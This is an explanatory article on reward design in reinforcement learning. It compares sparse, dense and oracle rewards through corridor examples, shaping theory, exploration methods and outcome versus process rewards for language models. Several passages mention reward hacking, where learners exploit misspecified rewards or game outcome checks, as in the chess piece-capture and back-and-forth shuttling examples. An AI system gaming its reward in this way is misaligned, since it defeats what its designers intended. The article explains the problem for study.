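# Sparse, dense and oracle rewards in reinforcement learning: correctness against ease of optimisation

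## The three kinds of reward and the two standards they are judged by

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that scores what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards later. Engineers use this method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models, and in each case somebody has to decide what earns the reward.

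A reward should match what its designers want, and the system should be able to learn from it in a reasonable amount of time. These two aims often conflict. A reward given only for success usually captures the goal accurately but provides very little information to learn from. Rewarding every step of apparent progress provides much more information, but sometimes teaches the system the wrong behaviour.

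### The learning loop

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard learning loop. At each step the learner observes a *state*, its current situation, and picks an *action* using its *policy*, the rule that maps states to actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The loop repeats until the episode ends, for instance because the learner has reached a goal.

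Training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, and usually counts later rewards for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 only the next reward counts. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99 and the only reward is a 1 at the end. A learner that reaches the end in 15 steps has a return of about 0.86, compared with about 0.84 for one that takes 17, so discounting mildly favours speed.

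Three further quantities follow from the return. The *value* V(s) of a state is the return to expect from it if a given policy makes every choice. Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the learner takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage, A, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. V\*, Q\* and A\* are the state value, action value and advantage under the best policy. No single action can improve on the best policy, so A\* is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The size of a negative A\* is the expected return lost by taking that action instead of a best one.

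### A corridor of eleven cells

In a simple example, a learner starts in cell 0 of a corridor whose cells are numbered 0 to 10. It can move one cell left or right at a time, and a move left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal, cell 10, is worth 1 and ends the episode. The designers want the learner to get there in as few moves as possible.

A sparse reward for this task gives 1 for entering cell 10 and 0 otherwise. A dense reward might keep that reward and add a small bonus for every move to the right. An oracle reward would score each move by its true effect on the task. A move to the right would get no penalty, and a move to the left would get a penalty equal to the loss caused by the detour.

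The eleven-cell corridor needs a discount γ above 0 and below 1, or the objective no longer favours reaching the goal in as few moves as possible. Murphy shows why with a shorter corridor of the same kind, with three cells in which the learner can act. With γ = 0, only the final move into the goal has any value. With γ = 1, both directions are worth the same in the middle cell, because a learner that goes the wrong way can always turn round and arrive later. Only an intermediate γ, 0.9 in his example, gives the shortest route the highest value.

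### Correctness

Correctness is the degree to which a reward ranks policies as the intended objective does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, formalise this ranking by giving each policy a single score, its value averaged over the possible starting states. Two rewards agree in a weaker sense if they have the same best policies, and in a stronger sense if they put all policies in the same order. The stronger sense implies the weaker, but not the reverse (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

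Suppose the designers of the corridor task add a small penalty for every move that starts in cells 1 to 9. If the penalty is small enough, walking straight to the goal is still best, so the altered reward passes the weaker test. It fails the stronger test because a policy that wanders for a very long time before reaching the goal can now score below one that never leaves cell 0, although the designers would rather the learner arrived late than not at all.

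Skalse and colleagues note that a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough for computing an optimal policy. In practice, training often stops before it reaches an optimal policy, and the policy the designers get then depends on how the reward ranks suboptimal policies.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states exactly when two rewards order all policies alike in a given environment. One reward must turn into the other through some combination of these operations:

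- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- moving reward around among the possible next states of an action, while leaving the action's expected reward as it was;
- *potential-based shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any score of states.

Shaping matters most for the trade-off between correctness and ease of optimisation, since it can turn a sparse reward into a dense one. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known bugs to hand-made bonuses that were not potential-based. A potential-based bonus is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one, so the bonuses cancel along an episode and leave only a constant.

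The two grades of correctness can coincide for terms added to a reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that if an added term never changes the set of best policies, whatever the original reward is, then it never changes the ranking of policies either. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal model of the loop above.) To see why, suppose the original reward is zero everywhere, so that every policy is equally good. The added term must keep them equally good, so every policy must collect the same expected amount from it. Adding that amount to every policy's score leaves the ranking unchanged under any original reward.

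Some rankings of policies cannot be expressed by any reward of the usual kind. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for any policy there is some reward under which it is optimal. But the paper also finds that in a two-state environment with four policies, any reward that gives three of the policies equal value must give the fourth the same value. A designer therefore cannot make those three tie and the fourth better. So the stronger grade of correctness is sometimes impossible to achieve, however careful the designer.

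These results all compare one reward with another. The intended objective may exist only in the designers' heads, and no theorem can prove that a reward matches it. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates the gap between reward and objective with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food, water and daughter. Van Roy calls the inaccurate wish *reward misspecification* and the damage from optimising it *reward hacking*.

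### Ease of optimisation

Ease of optimisation is how little experience and computation a given learner needs to reach a good policy. The learner has to find some reward (the exploration problem) and then work out which of its actions led to it (the credit assignment problem). In the corridor with a sparse reward, an untrained learner that moves at random has to reach cell 10 by chance before it can learn anything. It then has a single reward and a long record of moves, many of them in the wrong direction.

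As Murphy says, even a correct reward is not always easy to optimise. The difficulty depends a good deal on the learner's initial ability. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a video-generating model on puzzles with a reward for success alone. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised the model's success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%. On a harder puzzle called FlowFree, the rate went only from 2.4% to 2.5%. The reward was equally sparse in both cases, but on FlowFree the model almost never received it.

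Sparsity can also slow learning without lowering final performance. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to turn a crystal to a target orientation. One version of the reward scored the direction and size of each turn. The other subtracted 1 at every step and added 100 when the crystal reached the target. The agent learned more slowly with the second version, but performance was the same by the end of training.

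A dense reward can still be hard to learn from. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) repeats the usual advice to prefer dense rewards, then compares two rewards that both give every state its own number. A computer program optimised one of them for fast learning. The other was chosen so that the best action had almost the same value as its rivals, and it performed much worse. A reward at every step helps only if it separates good actions from bad ones clearly enough for the learner to detect the difference.

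### The common view

Put the three corridor rewards against the two standards and the usual picture looks like this.

| Reward | Correctness | Ease of optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 1 for entering cell 10 | High: it pays for the goal and nothing else | Low: no feedback until the learner first arrives |
| Dense: the same, plus a bonus for each move right | Doubtful: shuttling back and forth also collects bonuses | High: feedback from the first move |
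| Oracle: each move scored by its true effect on the task | High, by definition | High, at least in theory |

The table gives the common view, which the following sections test. Several of its entries are less certain than they look. Rating the sparse reward "high" on correctness assumes that the designers have described success properly, which is easy for a corridor task and much harder for most things people want done. The bottom row describes an ideal reward that someone would still have to build.

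The table also leaves out the work of designing a reward. Mu, Liu and Su (2024) report in *DrS* that a hand-written dense reward for a robot opening a cabinet door took over 100 lines of code, with 10 candidate terms. A sparse reward for such a task only checks whether the robot has finished.

### A scale, and a word with several meanings

Sparse and dense are the ends of a scale. Mu and colleagues describe a "semi-sparse" reward in between, which depends on the stage the robot has reached: approaching the handle, pulling the door, or holding it steady. The fixed penalty in the crystal experiment gives a non-zero reward at every step, but the paper calls it sparse. That is reasonable, because an identical penalty for every action doesn't show which action was better. *Avalon* (2022) presents a set of simulated survival worlds in which the reward at each moment is the learner's change in energy.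 It describes this reward as technically dense but effectively sparse, since energy rises only when the learner eats, and finding food is the whole task.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proposes a sharper distinction, in which a reward is dense if a learner that always takes the largest immediate reward would behave optimally, and sparse if it would not. Take the task of reproducing a sequence of symbols. If each correct symbol is rewarded at once, this greedy learner performs perfectly, so the reward is dense. If the learner receives the reward for its correct symbols only when it makes a mistake or finishes, the greedy learner makes a mistake on purpose to collect the reward immediately, so the reward is sparse. The test is useful because it depends on whether the feedback encourages the right actions, not merely on how often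 it arrives.

"Oracle reward" has no settled definition. It often means the ground-truth reward, against which researchers score a learned one. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term this way in its "oracle regret ratio", which measures how much performance a system loses by training on a learned reward instead of the true one. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) likewise uses oracle rewards, which depend on an episode's history as well as its current state, to generate artificial labels in place of human ones. An oracle reward in this sense is not necessarily easy to learn from, because a ground-truth reward may be sparse.

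In other work, the oracle is a perfect player. Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Knowledge Graphs*, trained a system on text adventure games, which by default give a reward only for finishing. They added a small reward whenever the system made the same move as a perfect walkthrough in the same situation. In the game *9:05*, a system that started from scratch took about 1,267 steps to finish after training with the extra reward, compared with 1,916 without it. The shortest solution takes 25 steps. Ammanabrolu and Riedl call this reward dense, which is a better term than oracle because a system that strays from the walkthrough gets no guidance until it returns to it.

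The same paper also uses a reward much closer to the ideal. TextWorld, a program that generates simple text games, gives +1 for an action that brings the end of the quest nearer, −1 for one that lengthens the shortest remaining solution, and 0 otherwise. It can do this because it generated the game and has the solution.

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) comes closest. It trains a system on the real task to obtain Q\*, then judges each action by how far its value falls short of the best available action's. The negative of that shortfall is the advantage A\*.

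Here, an oracle reward is one that both ranks policies as the intended objective does and shows the learner at each step how good its action was. Ground truth alone does not qualify, and neither does a perfect player's advice if following it would change which policy is best. The definition also has an awkward feature, seen in the blind-spots study, where the task had to be solved before the judge could be built.

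### Outcome and process rewards in language models

The same contrast appears under different names in language model training. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). An *outcome reward* scores the finished answer, while a *process reward* scores the steps leading to it.

An outcome reward is about as sparse as a reward can be. *OPPO* (2026), a method for training models on mathematics, gives a reward of 1 if the final number matches the correct answer exactly and 0 if it does not. A response can be up to 8,192 tokens long, and if the answer is wrong, the reward does not show where the model went wrong. To address this, OPPO runs the same model over its own response a second time with the correct answer added to the prompt, and compares how likely each token is with and without it. The paper calls this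 a "self-oracle", using "oracle" in yet another sense.

Process rewards can be computed without a human marking each line. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) values a partial response by the expected final reward if a reference model completes it. Sampling many completions and counting how often they succeed gives an estimate of this value. In the terms used for the corridor, this is the reference model's value function, so the outcome reward and this kind of process reward use the same definition of success.

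*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives part of the reason why outcome rewards work for language models despite being sparse. At each token, the training algorithm uses the rewards accumulated from that token to the end rather than the raw reward, so a single reward at the end reaches every earlier step. Common algorithms also subtract an estimate of the value to estimate the advantage, which the book notes has the same form as potential-based shaping. The learner can therefore supply some of the density that a designer might otherwise write into the reward, which is one reason why people who agree about the definitions still disagree about what to do.

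### Four views of the trade-off

One view is that designers should reward only the outcome, since that is what they want, and rely on better learners and more computation to make up for the lack of guidance. Another is that they should reward progress along the way, because a learner that never receives a reward learns nothing, and that careful design can keep the resulting errors small. A more ambitious view is that a reward built from the value function of the right objective would in principle be both correct and informative, so the practical task is to approximate that reward. The last view is that no reward is best for every learner. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) supports this view by proving that performance on the true objective improves slowly when a reward barely distinguishes between the outputs a model is likely to produce at the start of training.

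## The case for rewarding only the outcome

Recognising success is often much easier than knowing how to achieve it. Anyone can see whether each face of a Rubik's cube is a single colour, even if they can't solve the cube. People who favour outcome rewards base their case on this difference. A designer who can check the result can write a correct reward without knowing the method.

Programs can check the outcomes of many language-model tasks automatically. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers apply reinforcement learning to language models, describes several such checks, including comparing a mathematical answer with the known one and running code against its tests. Neither of these checks contains any information about how to solve the problem. The survey credits the developers of DeepSeek-R1 with showing that rewards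 of this kind can substantially improve mathematical reasoning.

### Rewarding what, not how

Sutton and Barto (2018) give the classic statement of this view in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook. They advise designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their example, a chess program should get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. If it also got rewards for taking pieces, it might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

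A reward for the outcome alone can still be dense. Sutton and Barto describe a walking robot that receives a reward at every time step in proportion to its forward motion, and a vat of bacteria whose controller is rewarded for the rate at which the bacteria produce a useful chemical. In both cases, what the designers want accumulates continuously, so an accurate reward is dense. Outcome rewards are sparse in tasks like chess, where only the final result counts.

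A reward for the outcome can also be incorrect. One of the chapter's exercises describes a robot that gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and shows no improvement. The robot has no incentive to escape quickly, as in the short corridor with γ = 1. A penalty of 1 for every step before escape would give it one.

A reward on the result also leaves the learner free to find methods the designer never thought of. The usual example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, cite it as a case of superhuman performance from a simple, well-defined reward. A bonus for moves that human experts favour would have discouraged any good move the experts had overlooked. However, Go suits outcome rewards better than most tasks do, because one side wins every game of self-play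 and the program therefore always has successes to learn from.

An outcome reward also has fewer parts that can go wrong. The hand-written reward for opening a cabinet door in the previous section had 10 candidate terms, and a learner might collect any of them without opening the door. If the reward only checks whether the door is open, that check is the only thing the learner can exploit, although learners do sometimes game outcome checks, as a later section discusses.

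Designers usually know something about how to do the task. Sutton and Barto suggest putting that knowledge into the learner's initial policy or initial value function, where training can correct any mistakes. A chess program whose initial policy favours a bad opening will lose games and gradually abandon it, whereas a program rewarded for playing that opening will play it more reliably with more training.

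The most optimistic part of this view is that slow learning is an engineering problem. Better algorithms and more computation can make a sparse reward easier to learn from, but they cannot make an inaccurate reward accurate. However, some problems are easy to check but practically impossible to solve. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns a message into a short code. Checking whether a guessed message produces a given code takes a moment, but cryptographers design these functions so that finding such a message is no easier than blind guessing. A reward of 1 for a correct guess would be perfectly accurate but useless for learning. The optimism therefore depends on most tasks of interest having more structure than this, which seems likely but does not follow from their being easy to check.

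### The cost of waiting for a success

The corridor from the previous section shows how much experience a learner can need when the reward is sparse. Let the goal be cell n, with n = 10 in the original version. Before its first reward, the learner has no reason to prefer either direction, so suppose it moves left or right with equal probability.

Let T(k) be the average number of moves the learner needs to get from cell k to cell k + 1 for the first time. From cell 0, where a move left changes nothing, each move has a one-half chance of working, so T(0) = 2. From any later cell, the learner makes one move, and half the time it goes the wrong way. It then has to get back from k − 1 to k before trying again:

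T(k) = 1 + ½(T(k − 1) + T(k)), so T(k) = T(k − 1) + 2

The successive cells therefore take 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 2n moves, and the total is

2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1)

With n = 10, the learner needs 110 moves on average to reach the goal, while the shortest route takes 10. Doubling the corridor's length raises the average to 420, which makes exploration roughly four times as slow.

Now change one rule, so that every wrong move sends the learner back to cell 0. Let E(n) be the average number of moves it needs to reach cell n. It first has to reach cell n − 1 and then make one more move, which half the time sends it back to the beginning:

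E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + ½E(n), so E(n) = 2E(n − 1) + 2

Adding 2 to both sides gives E(n) + 2 = 2(E(n − 1) + 2). The quantity E(n) + 2 therefore doubles with each extra cell, starting from 2 when n = 0, and so

E(n) = 2^(n+1) − 2

The average is now 2,046 moves for 10 cells and 2,097,150 for 20, because reaching the goal is equivalent to tossing a coin until it lands heads 10 or 20 times in a row. Long calculations are somewhat like this resetting corridor, since a single mistake usually makes the answer wrong.

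The ordinary and resetting corridors have the same reward and the same best policy, but the chance of a first success shrinks at a different rate in each as the task gets longer.

### Finding the first success sooner

Supporters of outcome rewards have several ways to reduce this problem. One is an *exploration bonus*, a temporary reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The online guide *Sparse Rewards* describes a version called curiosity, which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017. The learner generates this reward from its own prediction errors. In the resetting corridor, a learner with a bonus for new cells would get its first reward at cell 1, which takes only two moves on average to reach. It could learn to go there reliably, then look for cell 2, and so on.

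An exploration bonus changes the reward while it lasts. In a small, predictable environment, it fades as the learner becomes familiar with every state, leaving only the outcome reward. The bonus can fail badly in an unpredictable environment, because a source of random noise, such as static on a screen, keeps producing prediction errors. Designers can limit this problem by reducing the bonus to zero on a schedule.

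Yang and colleagues list several exploration methods for language models, including some that do not change the reward. *Temperature sampling* makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often, and *tree search* explores several continuations of a partial answer.

A *curriculum* starts with an easy version of the task and then makes it harder. In the resetting corridor, the designer could start the learner in cell 9, one move from the goal, then in cell 8 once it has learned the right move in cell 9, and so on back to cell 0. Suppose a wrong move returns the learner to the cell where the episode began, and one success is enough to learn the right move. When the learner starts d moves from the goal, it needs two moves on average to get past the starting cell, the only one it has not yet learned, and then d − 1 moves to reach the goal. Each stage therefore takes d + 1 moves on average, and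 the whole curriculum takes 2 + 3 + … + 11 = 65.

Another remedy is to relabel failures. *Sparse Rewards* describes *hindsight experience replay*, a method that Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017. If a learner aims for cell 10 but only gets to cell 4, its attempt still shows how to reach cell 4. The method stores the attempt as a success at that easier goal, so the learner learns something from almost every attempt. Someone still has to decide what counts as a goal and provide a way to check each one, so the guide is too generous in saying that the method needs no domain knowledge. The method suits tasks whose goals resemble one another, such as places to reach. It is less clear how to relabel a muddled proof as a correct proof of something else.

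Finally, the designer can start with a learner that is already fairly good. Sutton and Barto advise putting prior knowledge in the initial policy, and developers do this when they apply reinforcement learning to a *pretrained* language model, one that has already learned to predict large amounts of text. By the earlier reasoning, a learner that moves right with probability p takes an average of (p^(−n) − 1)/(1 − p) moves in the resetting corridor. With p = 0.9, that is about 19 moves for 10 cells.

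| Corridor and learner | Average moves, goal in cell 10 | Average moves, goal in cell 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corridor, random moves | 110 | 420 |
| Resetting corridor, random moves | 2,046 | 2,097,150 |
| Resetting corridor, curriculum (total for all stages) | 65 | 230 |
| Resetting corridor, learner that moves right 90% of the time | 19 | 72 |

A good starting policy helps a lot here, but the number of moves needed still grows exponentially with the number of cells. With 100 cells, even the learner that moves right 90% of the time needs about 376,000 moves to reach the goal. A later section covers the evidence on how often pretrained models succeed at real tasks.

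These remedies also qualify the claim that the designer needs no knowledge of the method. To build a curriculum, the designer must know which situations are close to success, and pretraining usually relies on examples of people doing similar things. But this knowledge goes into the training setup instead of the reward, so a mistake usually wastes time without changing the goal.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

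Even when a learner has some successes to study, it still has to work out which steps were responsible for them. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a reward for each step has only a small advantage over a single total reward.

They study *offline* learning, in which the learner receives a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot collect more. Each episode has H steps, and H is called the *horizon*. With process data, the learner sees the true reward r\*(s, a) for every step. With outcome data, it sees the same states and actions but only the total reward R, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

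The learner begins with a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. For each candidate r, it adds up the rewards that r would assign to the steps of an episode and compares the sum with the recorded total. It then picks the candidate with the smallest squared error over all the recorded episodes:

r̂ = the candidate r that minimises Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

This is ordinary least-squares regression, much like working out the prices of individual goods from receipts that show only the total. If bread and milk cost 5, bread and eggs cost 3, and milk and eggs cost 4, then bread must cost 2, milk 3 and eggs 1. To turn this into a learning method, Jia and colleagues split the data in half. They estimate the step rewards from one half and use those estimates to fill in the missing rewards in the other. Any offline algorithm designed for step rewards can then use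 the completed data.

The danger is that the learner will use the estimated rewards to judge a policy that behaves differently from the one that produced the data. How much this matters depends on the *coverage coefficient* (the paper calls it state-action concentrability):

C = the largest value of (how often the new policy takes action a in state s at step h) / (how often the data-collecting policy does)

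If the new policy takes some action in 60% of episodes and the data-collecting policy took it in 3%, the ratio for that action is 20. If the data-collecting policy never took it, the ratio is infinite.

Let J(π) be the true expected total for a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the total that the estimated rewards predict for it. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / N)

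where N is the number of recorded episodes, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The error halves when the amount of data quadruples. For a fixed error, the data requirement grows in proportion to C and to H³, so an episode twice as long may need eight times as much data if C stays the same. The H³ is an upper limit from the proof, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could reduce it.

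The bound depends on C, which measures how well the data cover individual choices, even though the data record only totals for whole episodes. Covering whole episodes would require far more data. In a task with ten steps and two options at each, where the choice at one step has no effect on the next situation, random choices include any particular option half the time, so C is 2. They produce any particular sequence of ten choices only once in 1,024 episodes on average, so the same ratio for whole episodes is 1,024. With 20 steps, C is still 2, but the ratio for whole episodes is over a million.

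Coverage of individual steps is enough, even though errors in the estimated rewards could cancel within an episode. The estimates might be too high early on and too low later, so that the totals still look right. A new policy that combined the early and late parts differently might then break the cancellation.

The proof rules this out for states that appear often in the data. Many different episodes pass through such a state, and what happens next depends only on the state, not on how the learner reached it. If the error accumulated by that point varied between episodes, later errors could not reliably cancel it, and some totals would be visibly wrong. The accumulated error must therefore be nearly the same each time the learner reaches that state. The errors cancel in the same way for a new policy that keeps to well-covered states.

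If the estimated totals were exactly right, each state would have a fixed accumulated error, and the error on a single step would be the next state's accumulated error minus the current state's. This difference is a potential-based shaping term with γ = 1. Adding such a term does not change how policies are ranked, so the regression need not recover the true step rewards.

The square root in the bound comes from the same argument. The expected error for the new policy is at most about √(H³ · C · e), where e is the average squared error of the totals under the data-collecting policy. Regression makes e shrink roughly in proportion to log(M/δ)/N, and substituting this rate for e gives the theorem.

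Step rewards would not remove the need for coverage. Jia and colleagues note that in the worst case any offline method needs a number of episodes proportional to C divided by the square of the permitted error. Learning from outcomes alone therefore increases the number of episodes needed by at most a factor polynomial in the horizon. They conclude that any gap between outcome and step rewards in practice probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. This is good evidence that, with adequate data, the difficulty of learning from outcomes is an engineering problem.

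### When no attempt has succeeded

The theorem does not help a learner that has never succeeded. In the resetting corridor with a limit of ten moves per episode, a random learner reaches the goal only if all ten moves are to the right, which happens on average once in 1,024 episodes. A set of 100 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no success. Every episode's total reward is then 0, so a reward function that is 0 everywhere fits the data perfectly, and under that estimate all policies are equally good.

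The coverage coefficient C is 1,024 here, because the best policy makes the final move into the goal in every episode and the random learner makes it in one out of 1,024. With 20 cells and 20 moves, C is over a million. The phrase "polynomial in the horizon" is accurate, but in this example C itself grows exponentially with the horizon because random exploration so rarely reaches the goal.

True step rewards would not help the learner either, since in the corridor they are 0 for every move except the last. In the theorem, process data means only the step rewards that add up to the total. Most people want more from a process reward, namely feedback that shows whether a step makes later success more likely. This comparison does not cover such rewards, including the advantage-based ones that Jia and colleagues analyse separately.

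The result is also weaker for language models than its motivation suggests. When each action is a token, the state includes all the text so far, so two answers never reach the same state again once they diverge. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering states and actions then amounts to covering whole episodes. The improvement from 1,024 to 2 in the ten-step example therefore disappears.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, deals with a learner that can collect its own data. Its algorithm explores through optimism. It selects reward and value estimates that fit the reward totals observed so far and predict a high return, then runs the corresponding policy. If the return is lower than predicted, those estimates no longer fit the data and the algorithm selects others.

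The number of episodes it needs again grows with H³, but now depends on the coverage coefficient of the best possible data instead of the existing data. In the ten-move resetting corridor, data spread evenly over the 20 combinations of cell and direction would have a coefficient of at most 20, compared with 1,024 for random exploration. A learner that explores deliberately can therefore avoid needing an exponential number of episodes in this case, which is the strongest theoretical argument for keeping the reward sparse and improving the learner. The guarantee assumes that the learner's candidate functions can represent the true rewards and values closely enough. It also bounds only the number of episodes, and Chen and colleagues describe the general algorithm's central optimisation as computationally inefficient, though they have a simpler version for environments without randomness.

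They also show that the offline method can fail when the learner collects its own data. An algorithm that first fits a reward function and then uses it to guide exploration can get stuck in a region that provides no new information, and in the worst case no number of episodes is enough. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and values together.

Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem that shows the limits of even good exploration. The learner knows exactly how the environment works but doesn't know the reward, which depends on d numbers. The number of episodes it needs grows roughly as d² if it sees the reward for each step, but exponentially in d if it sees only the total. This is a lower bound on the data required, so better algorithms or more computing power cannot remove it.

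## The case for rewarding progress along the way

In Chen and colleagues' two-step problem, step rewards make an otherwise impractical task manageable. People who favour rewarding progress think such cases are common, and that designers usually have some idea of what progress looks like.

The practice comes from animal training. A rat learns to press a lever sooner if the trainer starts by feeding it whenever it approaches the lever, rather than waiting for it to press the lever by accident. Psychologists call this *shaping*. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that artificial learners need the same help, because a bare description of a task leaves out most of what people already know about doing it.

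Supporters argue that feedback soon after an action speeds up learning. Some also argue that it is safer, because it leaves the learner less room to reach the goal in unexpected ways. There is much better evidence for the claim about speed.

### How far ahead the learner must look

Laud measures the difficulty of a reward by its *reward horizon*, the number of moves a learner must look ahead to judge an action. More exactly, it is the smallest H for which an action that is nearly the best over the next H moves is also nearly the best overall. This only has to hold in the states that some near-optimal policy visits.

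In the corridor with a sparse reward, the horizon is 10. A learner in cell 0 that looks nine moves ahead finds no reward in either direction. If the designers instead gave a small penalty for every move to the left, the learner could tell the two directions apart from the next reward alone, and the horizon would be 1.

A shorter horizon leaves fewer possibilities to compare. In the corridor, there are 1,024 sequences of ten moves but only two sequences of one move. Laud uses this idea in a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of H moves from a state often enough to estimate each sequence's average return. The algorithm then fixes the first move of the best sequence and repeats from the states that move leads to.

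Laud proves that the number of episodes this algorithm needs may grow exponentially with H, but does not depend on the number of states in the environment. A huge environment is therefore manageable if the learner can settle each choice locally. The exponential growth is a worst case. On an open grid where the learner can move in four directions, only 2H² + 2H + 1 cells lie within H moves, and he argues that an algorithm that sampled cells instead of whole plans could learn in polynomial time.

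Laud tested the idea on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, using *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of Q for every action in every state. The learner started in one corner, had to reach the opposite one, and lost a point for almost every step. Laud added bonuses that gave accurate guidance only after every H moves, and varied H from 1 to 198, the length of the shortest route. Each increase in H from 1 to 10 slowed learning. Larger values generally slowed it further, though not perfectly steadily, and at 198 the bonuses made almost no difference.

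The best policy was the same in every version, so this is good evidence that delay alone slows learning. It is weaker evidence that dense rewards are practical, because Laud computed the bonuses from the true values of the states, which a designer normally doesn't know until someone has solved the task. In another experiment that needed less of this knowledge, he used the true values only in cells spaced every 4, 7 or 10 moves along the way and gave all other cells the same low score. Learning was still faster than with no bonuses.

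### Making the best action stand out

Even immediate feedback helps little if good and bad actions have almost the same value. The *action gap* is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. In the corridor with a sparse reward and γ = 0.99, moving right from cell 0 is worth 0.914 and moving left is worth 0.904, so the gap is about 0.009, which small errors in the learner's estimates could easily hide.

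*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* turns this into a method for designing rewards. The designer first specifies the policy they want the learner to end up with. A *linear program*, a standard technique for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints, then chooses the rewards:

maximise δ, subject to

- Q(s, target action) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ, for every state s and every other action a;
- every reward lies between −1 and 1.

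δ is the target action's smallest advantage over any alternative. A linear program can solve this problem because, once the policy is fixed, each Q is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend only on how often and how soon the learner visits each state. Without the limits on reward size, the program could increase δ indefinitely by scaling up all the rewards.

The program also repeats the first constraint with a smaller discount factor, so that the target policy is still best for a learner that gives less weight to the future. The paper defines a reward's *subjective discount* as the lowest discount factor at which the reward still favours the target policy. A low subjective discount is much like a short reward horizon, since the learner can act well while mostly ignoring what happens later.

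A carelessly chosen reward function is unlikely to make the intended policy the best one. In an experiment on a small grid, researchers generated about 10 million reward functions by giving each state a random number, and only about 5,000 made the target policy the best one. Even among those, the speed of learning varied widely.

The paper then compares designed rewards on a corridor of 60 cells with a discount of 0.95. A reward for the goal alone had an action gap of about 0.0024. Adding a penalty of 1 for each step raised the gap to about 0.0509, and the learner improved much faster. The penalty helps a Q-learner explore, although it doesn't show which action was better. If all the estimates start at zero, every action the learner tries gets a lower estimate, so it turns to actions it has not tried. The paper cites a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons, who showed that learning time can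 grow exponentially with the number of states under a goal reward. With a step penalty, it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

A step penalty requires no knowledge of what progress looks like, so supporters of outcome rewards can use it too. A better test of progress rewards is whether *subgoals*, intermediate states with their own rewards, improve on it. The researchers put a subgoal in every third cell and gave all 19 a reward of −0.7, slightly higher than the −1 for other cells. The learner improved more slowly than with the step penalty and goal reward alone. It learned much faster when the linear program chose subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal than when the subgoal rewards were equal.

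The program also designed a reward with a separate number for every cell. Its subjective discount was only 0.21, so even a learner that valued the next reward about a fifth as much as an immediate one would head for the goal. But the lowest subjective discount is not always best. Among the rewards the program built for the small grid, those with an intermediate subjective discount produced the best learning.

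### Rewarding only a few states

A reward with a different number for every state is hard for a person to read or check. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies how much guidance a designer can provide with rewards in only a few states. Its intended uses include educational games, where students have to understand the rewards, and systems whose rewards someone may have to debug.

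They first define how informative a reward is. Let D(s, a) be the return that the learner loses under the original reward by taking action a in state s instead of a best action. This is the advantage A\* with its sign reversed. Let D_h(s, a) be the loss that is visible under the new reward to a learner that looks only h moves ahead and follows the best policy after its first action. The informativeness of the new reward is then

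I = −Σ max(0, D(s, a) − D_h(s, a))

where the sum covers all states, all actions that are not best, and several values of h. The highest possible score is zero, which means that even a short look ahead reveals the full cost of every mistake.

In the corridor, moving left from cell 5 loses about 0.019 in the long run. Under the sparse reward, a learner that looks three moves ahead detects no loss, so the mistake lowers the score by 0.019. A learner that looks five moves ahead can detect that moving right reaches the goal in time and moving left doesn't, so in that case the mistake doesn't lower the score.

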